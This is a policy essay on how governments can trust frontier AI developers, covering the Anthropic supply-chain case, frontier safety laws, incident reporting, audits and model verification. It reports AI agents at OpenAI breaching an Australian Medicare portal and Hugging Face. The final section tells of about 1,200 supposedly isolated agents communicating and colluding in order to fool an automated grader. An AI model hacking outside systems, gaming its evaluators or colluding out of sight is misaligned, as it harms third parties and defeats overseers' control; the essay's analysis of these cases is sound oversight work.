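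American officials who defend a jurisdiction test have trouble objecting when Europeans apply one to the United States. They can point out that American companies may challenge orders before independent judges, which is a real difference. But European customers can't take part in proceedings they never hear about, and section 702 applies specifically to foreigners. A European ministry could reasonably trust American law more than Chinese law and still prefer a provider outside the reach of both.

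### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded the American developer Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

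The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently. One law applies only if an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under that law and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her conclusion that Anthropic's technology was "no riskier" than any other "black box" model. Officials had argued that they could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models and that it might keep backdoor access to them, but Lin found that it had no such access.

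The other law, a 2018 act on federal purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this act. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude and might add others, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would fail when needed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but held that the law depends on the company's actions, not its motives.

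In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the court allowed the government to exclude a supplier without doubting its benevolence or ability. The department complained that Anthropic kept to principles the department did not accept. An army can fairly want equipment that works when ordered. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, whereas the usual fear about a foreign supplier is that it is hiding something. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, summarised in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought that Congress had passed the act to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

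The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

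Before the designation, according to MeriTalk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. He excluded the company instead, but foreign governments may take more interest in the proposal than in the designation. A European official deciding whether to rely on an American developer now has a recent example of Washington considering compulsion.

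## Rules that apply to every developer

A government can instead write one set of rules for all developers, wherever they are based. These rules also depend on trust, because a regulator has to take a company's word for whatever it doesn't check. The regulator can rely on voluntary promises, or require companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or hire outside auditors. The strictest option is to forbid the release of any model that the regulator hasn't approved.

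Four laws now impose duties of this kind on frontier developers.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yearly outside audit | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
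| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU's strictest duties apply from 10²⁵ operations, so they cover more models. The Illinois law applies even to developers with no office in the state, as long as people there can use their models.

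### Voluntary promises

In July 2023 the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced pledges from seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release and to let outsiders test them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a successor, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

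The accord has four layers. Each company must control and monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and sets no test method. The companies will meet to work out the standards themselves. The government therefore relies on the companies' own assurances for almost everything, including whether they have hired a suitable auditor.

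Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that dismissed its auditor next year would break its promise but probably not the law, although American consumer law punishes some deceptive public claims. Voluntary promises are faster, however. The signatories could start work the next day, whereas Illinois's audits begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law.

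### Published safety plans

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies much of this. SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

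Officials can easily check that a plan exists. They can also punish a company for a materially false statement about its risks, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. But they still have to trust the company on the plan's substance, because it decides which capabilities count as dangerous, runs the tests and summarises the results. Publication makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly, because it has 30 days after a significant change to publish the new plan and justify the change.

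Companies were publishing such plans before they had to. Twelve did so in 2025, though implementation "can be mixed", according to *Second key update* (2025), a page on the International AI Safety Report from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Much will depend on how officials use their new powers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

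These rules apply to companies of any origin, but they exempt smaller ones. California and Illinois require developers to publish a safety plan only if their annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A young Chinese laboratory with a very capable model but little revenue could therefore be exempt, while Alibaba's revenue would exceed that threshold. From January 2027, large private developers must also tell Illinois who owns 5% or more of them, which could help officials apply an ownership test later.

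### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Besides publishing a plan of what it intends to do, a company must tell the regulator when something goes wrong. The regulator again depends on the company, which may be the only party that knows about the incident. But failing to report by the legal deadline is an offence, and the law protects employees who report violations.

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows what such a duty is for. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from documents released to parliament in November 2026. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, though apparently no personal records. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and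 evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes the address as a generic inbox that staff check once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours later, took the portal offline on 15 September and told the prime minister's office on 19 September.

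OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and Services Australia took another five days to close the portal. A reporting duty could have shortened only the 29 days. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, nearly four weeks sooner. Those weeks mattered because anyone else could have found and used the same flaw. To shorten the 54 days, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its own tests. The last five days depended on Australian officials.

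ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since a hasty report may be wrong. Illinois deals with this by letting a developer file a short report within 72 hours and amend it later.

Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Telling the government also did not ensure that the public would be told, because the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach unless both sides consented.

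The Illinois law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Even if the law had required a report, it would have gone to Illinois officials, who have no duty under the law to warn a victim abroad.

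California's definition is almost the same, and Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such a requirement would have addressed the longest part of the Medicare delay. Engadget calls the request a reversal of OpenAI's earlier opposition to the bill, SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious about calling it a reversal, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor never mentioned SB 53 by name.

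On 10 November Australia announced that it would require rapid incident reports and independent evaluation from frontier companies, with a new regulator to enforce these rules. It has published no draft law, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the definitions, thresholds and penalties are still undecided. Information Age expects legislation in early 2027 (*Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

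Heavy penalties could discourage companies from looking for incidents that they would then have to report. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by a parliamentary committee. Regulators could not use the information in certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, but they could investigate independently and punish what they found. They would punish less but learn of incidents sooner, which seems worthwhile when the government can't detect the incidents itself.

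### Outside audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Each must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work.

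The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so they rely in part on what the auditor reports and what the developer chooses to remove.

Another limit, which may matter more, is that the company writes its own safety plan. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which mainly requires it to have a plan and follow it. Suppose the plan requires extra safeguards only once a model can design a biological weapon from start to finish. A model that could do nine-tenths of the work would need none, and the auditor could correctly report full compliance.

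TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. His reply does not address what auditors should measure.

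Two California bills introduced in 2025 address parts of this problem. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems against standards, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. The certifiers would check more than whether a company followed its own plan, but the state would have to trust the certifiers' standards. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

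The EU relies more on its own officials. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Its safety chapter also generally calls for independent outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the law.

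### Approval before release

None of these laws requires a frontier developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. China comes closer, since providers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, partly so that officials can control political content. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in which the US government examines frontier models before release.

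Under the other rules, a company can release a model unless someone finds a reason to stop it. Requiring approval shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to persuade the regulator before release. Even then, the regulator has to trust the company a good deal. Drug regulators approve medicines largely on the basis of trials that the manufacturers pay for, and an AI regulator without its own laboratory would likewise depend on the developer's test results.

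Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in or the Medicare breach either, because OpenAI's agents caused both during internal tests. To cover such cases, a regulator would have to approve training or testing, which would mean judging a model before anyone knew what it could do.

### Why people who distrust government still want rules

Polls show that many Americans distrust AI companies and doubt their government, but want more regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers an explanation. It finds that countries where people trust each other less have more regulation. In its model, some people are "civic" and others are willing to profit by harming the public, for instance by polluting. Citizens who expect most businesses to be civic see little need for rules, while those who expect the opposite want strict rules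 even if officials take bribes, because a corrupt regulator still prevents some of the harm.

In the model, regulation also affects trust. When corrupt officials regulate heavily, being civic is less rewarding, so fewer people become civic and the demand for rules persists. A society can therefore settle into either high trust with few rules or low trust with many.

The first half of this fits the American polls, but the second may not apply to AI, because the research concerned trust among people in general and rules for ordinary businesses. A 72-hour reporting deadline for a few very large companies is unlikely to make a society less honest, and may build trust by making the companies' conduct visible. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has presented his country's planned standards as a way to build public confidence in AI.

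### Starting gently and escalating

Even a distrustful government needn't start with its harshest measure. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend that regulators begin with persuasion and escalate to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if a company doesn't cooperate. They picture this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because it settles most cases. This approach preserves the goodwill of companies that want to behave well, which constant threats might destroy, while the others know that penalties will increase if they don't cooperate. The regulator should also become more lenient when a company improves.

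Australia is roughly following this advice in its response to the Medicare breach, since it plans to introduce compulsory rules after voluntary disclosure failed. The approach has a weakness, however, because a regulator can escalate only if it finds out that a company has failed to cooperate, and Australia found out from OpenAI. Incident reporting and some independent checks therefore have to come early, even if the penalties stay mild.

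The penalties at the top of the pyramid must also be severe enough to make companies cooperate with the milder measures at the base. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois counts as large, and 0.015% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. If the larger company could save $10 million by skipping a safety test and saw a one-in-four chance of a maximum fine, it would expect to pay $750,000, though concern for its reputation might still deter it. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

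Starting with persuasion also works poorly when the harm is irreversible. A regulator can raise a factory's fines after a small spill, but a catastrophic AI failure might leave no chance to impose tougher penalties. This supports stricter rules from the start for the few dangers that could be that severe, even if persuasion is enough for the rest.

### When users judge the regulator

These theories mostly take the regulator's effort for granted. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models it with evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the choices of those who do better. In the model, users decide whether to trust and use an AI system, its creators decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules.

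A user gains from a safe system, gains less or loses from an unsafe one, and gets nothing by not using one. A creator earns money when people use its system, but making the system safe costs *c*. An effective regulator imposes a penalty *u* on creators of unsafe systems, so under effective regulation a creator does better by making its system safe when *u* > *c*. A regulator receives a benefit *r* when people use AI, but enforcing the rules costs *k*, and punishing offenders costs extra.

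Suppose *r* is 5 and *k* is 2. If users trust AI without considering whether regulators are effective, a lax regulator gets 5 and an effective one gets 3. Regulators therefore copy the lax one, creators stop paying for safety, and users who are harmed stop trusting AI. If users trust AI only where regulators are effective, the lax regulator gets nothing and the effective one still gets 3. The paper's main result is that such users can sustain effective regulation, safe AI and trust, provided that enforcement doesn't cost too much. Governments can also reward regulators for good work, which produces some trust and safety if the AI isn't too risky for users.

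The model's assumption that users can recognise an effective regulator is doubtful, because trust in regulators seems to follow party loyalty and general opinions of a country. Many people also use AI that they distrust, so a regulator may lose little by being lax. The model leaves out people who never use AI but could be harmed by it, and these people cannot respond by using it less. Public audit results and incident figures would help users judge regulators, although Illinois will keep individual incident reports confidential and publish only anonymous totals.

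### How strict the rules should be

Critics of compulsory rules argue that they favour companies that are already large. Compliance has fixed costs, so a $5 million programme would cost 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.025% for one earning $20 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill may be evidence of this. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). OpenAI has also proposed its own federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. Large companies may back rules that their rivals would find harder to meet, or rules that require what they already do.

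This argument is weaker against the current state laws, which exempt smaller developers from the most expensive duties. The three laws are also similar enough that a company doesn't have to build a different compliance programme for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. A young company approaching $500 million in revenue would still face new costs all at once.

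Voluntary arrangements can also favour large companies. In August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies to clear up confusion about frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with rules they couldn't see. A published law at least lets new developers read the requirements they must meet.

How much a rule slows development depends on what it requires. Filing a short incident report takes hours and delays no model. Requiring approval could delay a useful medical or scientific system for months. The regulator would also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public would notice a disaster it allowed more readily than benefits it delayed. A government would need enough skilled people to handle approvals without long queues. When Australia announced its plans, the head of the Australian Computer Society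 asked "Where are those people in the plan?", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Voluntary rules also have the advantage that companies know their systems best and can change a test within days, while a legislature may take years. But that knowledge helps the public only if companies use it to protect people, and their motives are what many Americans distrust most. There is already a good case for compulsory reporting and audits, because the burden is small compared with the possible harm. The case for requiring approval before release is weaker until regulators can test models well enough to know which ones to refuse.

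## How outsiders can check a developer's claims

Safety plans, incident reports and audits protect the public only if someone can find out whether a company's statements are true. Verification means establishing this with evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Supporters of shared standards hope that verification can replace judgements about a developer's country. Their argument has four premises:

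1. A developer's origin reveals little about a particular model.
2. Testing the model, or examining the company, gives direct evidence of whether it is safe.
3. Parties who distrust each other can accept the same result.
4. A developer that people distrust can therefore earn acceptance by passing.

### How well the premises hold up

Origin is a poor guide to a model's technical qualities, since Chinese models differed from one another in CAISI's tests. Origin matters more for a service that the developer continues to run, because the developer's government could still give it secret orders after the service had passed every test.

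A test gives direct evidence, but mainly about how a model behaves under the conditions of the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it was very hard to ensure that results are informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to several agents working together. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The problem may be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities they test are also getting harder to measure.

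Some evidence suggests that different governments can use the same test results. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. But the two institutes had already agreed to work together, so this shows only that allies can share test results. A government that distrusted the tester would want to repeat the test with its own experts, which it couldn't do if the questions were private.

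The claim that distrusted developers can earn acceptance has the least evidence behind it. Years of code inspection may have gained Huawei some acceptance in Britain, but it didn't last. The American order against DeepSeek depends on who developed a model, so a good test result wouldn't lift it. Passing a test can change a government's mind only if the test covers the government's reason for distrust, which is often the developer's legal position rather than its model.

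### What a check is worth

Coleman's condition can show how much a check should matter. In the earlier example, a ministry that stood to gain 10 units or lose 90 had to be more than 90% sure of the developer. Suppose an outside check catches 80% of untrustworthy developers before they do any harm. The ministry drops those developers and loses nothing. The remaining 20% still cost it 90 each, so the expected loss from an untrustworthy developer falls to 0.2 × 90 = 18. The ministry should now rely on the developer if

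10p > 18(1 − p), or p > 18/28 ≈ 0.64

More generally, if the check catches a share d of untrustworthy developers, the condition is

p > (1 − d)L / (G + (1 − d)L)

We get the same answer by working out how much a pass should raise the ministry's confidence. Of 1,000 developers that each have a 64.3% chance of being trustworthy, about 643 are trustworthy and pass. Of the other 357, about 71 also pass. So about 643 of the 714 developers that pass are trustworthy, and a pass raises the ministry's confidence from 64.3% to 90%, the original threshold.

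A developer that starts at 0.5 would reach 0.83 after one pass, which isn't enough, and 0.96 after passing a second check of the same quality. But 0.96 assumes the two checks miss different developers. If both auditors run the same tests, they will tend to miss the same developers, and the second pass will add little.

The calculation also assumes that the check costs nothing, never fails a trustworthy developer and catches problems in time. Relaxing the first two assumptions changes the result modestly. If the check costs 1 unit and wrongly fails 5% of trustworthy developers, the condition becomes 9.5p > 18(1 − p) + 1, and the threshold rises to 0.69. The 80% catch rate is a more serious problem because nobody has measured it. An untrustworthy developer can prepare for a test it expects, so the rate may be lowest for the developers who deceive best.

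The catch rate also has to rise with the stakes. If the possible loss is 990, a check that catches 80% lowers the threshold only from 0.99 to 0.95. To bring it down to 0.64, the check would have to catch more than 98%.

### From verifiable claims to frontier AI auditing

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, examined to what extent AI developers could make *verifiable claims*, meaning statements precise enough for others to test against evidence. A statement like "we take safety seriously" is too vague to test, unlike "this model refuses 99% of the requests on this list." The report surveyed ways to support verifiable claims, including outside audits, records of how a company built a system, and secure hardware. It said that developers earn trust when they provide evidence for their claims, and are trustworthy when they do so routinely.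 It also warned that verifiable claims aren't enough for trustworthy development, partly because a company could prove many true statements without disclosing its worst problem.

Six years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to deal with that silence. An auditor with secure access to confidential information would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including information security, internal decisions and models that the public can't use. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to gain from more demand for audits.

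Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and looks at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
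- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's statements for granted. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at this level.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The levels are useful because "audited" can mean very different things. By their standard, no audit available today can rule out significant deception. A distrustful government fears that a company would be willing to deceive its auditor, so for now an audit can reduce that fear but can't remove it.

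### Following one claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that the model it offers users is the one that passed its safety tests. A user can't check this by chatting with the model, because a cheaper or altered model could reply just as convincingly. Checking the claim takes several steps.

A written standard has to define "the model" and "passed". A chatbot consists of its weights (the numbers set during training), the hidden instructions in each conversation, and filters that block some requests. If the standard covers only the weights, the developer could switch off a filter after the tests and its claim would still be true. The pass mark also has to be specific. If the model may comply with at most one in 1,000 harmful requests, an auditor needs to test about 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the model meets the standard,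 because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Before the tests, the developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files and gives it to the auditor. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes completely if even one weight changes, and it doesn't reveal the weights. The auditor can deposit a fingerprint of its test questions in the same way, so that neither side can change the model or the questions unnoticed after seeing the results.

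The auditor should compute the model's fingerprint itself and run the tests on a machine it controls, at its own office or the developer's. If the developer runs the model and passes on the answers, the auditor has to trust that the developer used the right model. A check can also fail at this stage for practical reasons, as when Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

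**Matching the tested model to the one in use.** In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. A provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights and can then attach a mathematical proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, question and reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. The check fails if a different model wrote the reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that preparing the fingerprint of a 400-billion-parameter model took about 39 minutes and checking a proof took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

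Producing the proofs is much harder and took 70 to 95 times as much time on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, as ordinary processing of the same text. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further limits. The prototype handles only 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It also works only with one type of model and a form of arithmetic that commercial services don't normally use.

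Because of the unusual arithmetic, an honest provider could fail the strict check unless it changed how it ran its whole service. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary processing with the version that FlashProve can prove, and none matched exactly throughout. Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve for Claude.

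If those problems were solved, the cost would be manageable, because an auditor needn't check every reply. Suppose a provider secretly answers 1% of requests with a different model. An auditor who picks 300 replies at random and demands a proof for each has a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Proving one reply in 10,000 at 80 times the usual cost would add only about 0.8% to the provider's bill. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which replies the auditor will pick.

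Attestation requires fewer resources. Some chips can compute a fingerprint of the software and files that a computer has loaded and sign it with a secret key from the manufacturer. The auditor compares this fingerprint with the one from the tests. Attestation can cover filters and hidden instructions as well as weights, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has stolen the key. Both attestation and FlashProve can show that a model is the one that was tested, but not that it is safe.

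The auditor publishes the fingerprint, the tests, the result and a list of what it couldn't examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A fingerprint makes this easy for model weights, because updating the weights changes the fingerprint and the old pass no longer applies. Developers update their products too often for a full audit each time, so auditors could rerun automated tests after every change and keep expert review for new models and serious incidents.

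### Which claims outsiders can check

A claim about which model is running is relatively easy to check because it has a definite answer that a computer can confirm. Many claims governments care about are harder to check.

| Claim | Main evidence | How well outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 99% of a fixed list of requests | The auditor repeats the test | Well |
| The model in use has the tested model's fingerprint | Proof or attestation | Well in principle, but few services could support it today |
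| The developer followed its own safety plan | Records and staff interviews | Partly, because records can be incomplete |
| The model can't help to build a biological weapon | Tests by experts | Partly, because the testers may not bring out its full ability |
| The model contains no hidden trigger | Tests, weights and training data | Hardly |
| The developer means well and will keep its promises | Its past conduct | Hardly |

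A developer can prove what it did more easily than what it intends. An audit can establish that a developer has never handed users' data to its government, but its managers, its owners or the law may change. A standard can at least require safeguards that make some bad conduct harder, such as encryption that stops the developer from reading users' data.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how outsiders can partly check a developer's claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risks from automating AI research were low and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey used in the argument. It later examined the August report with access to much more confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),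 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Inside access helped METR accept one of Anthropic's conclusions and question another, a distinction that a pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden.

Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions still leave the public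 trusting METR instead of Anthropic. METR does have less reason to make Anthropic look good.

### Certifying a management process

Some existing standards cover how an organisation manages AI and don't involve testing a model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system". The organisation must adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation does these things.

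A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for managing AI, not that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers. A company could keep its certificate while its newest model failed a safety test, as long as it had a working procedure for finding and responding to such failures. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer should read the stated scope.

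A developer's process still matters, because a test result describes only one version of a model, while a good process affects the next version too. Tests also can't show whether managers can overrule the safety team just before a release. A sensible standard for frontier developers would include both model tests and process checks.

The planned European standards come somewhat closer to testing the product. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

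Showing that a system is accurate and robust requires measuring the system itself, so a good management process isn't enough. But a hiring tool and a medical device need different thresholds, and the company has to justify many of its own. The AI Act also lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The standards for these systems aren't aimed at frontier models in general, which are covered by separate duties and a code of practice. If a frontier developer advertised compliance with one of these standards, the claim would cover a particular product, not the model behind it.

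### Outside, inside and document access

What an auditor can find depends largely on the access the developer gives it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. *White-box* access adds the model's inner workings, such as its weights and the calculations that produce its answers. *Outside-the-box* access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

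With white-box access, an auditor can design much stronger attacks, because it can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. It can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether the model still has a dangerous ability that its refusals conceal. The auditor can use documents to decide where to look, and by searching the training data it might find a hidden trigger that test questions would miss.

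*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Querying a system gives concrete evidence of how it behaves, whatever its design, and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. An auditor who saw only documents could not check the developer's account of the model's behavior. The paper's position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not sufficient.

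The best arrangement combines all three, but it also creates the most risk of theft, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies can reduce the risk by having auditors work on company premises and machines, under confidentiality agreements. They can also give auditors fairly extensive access to documents without sharing the weights. For its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

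### What METR could and could not establish at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that much can go unchecked even when a company cooperates. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that its agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned, and let them talk with nine researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

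They established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to work out how an automated scorer would grade their tests so they could fool it.

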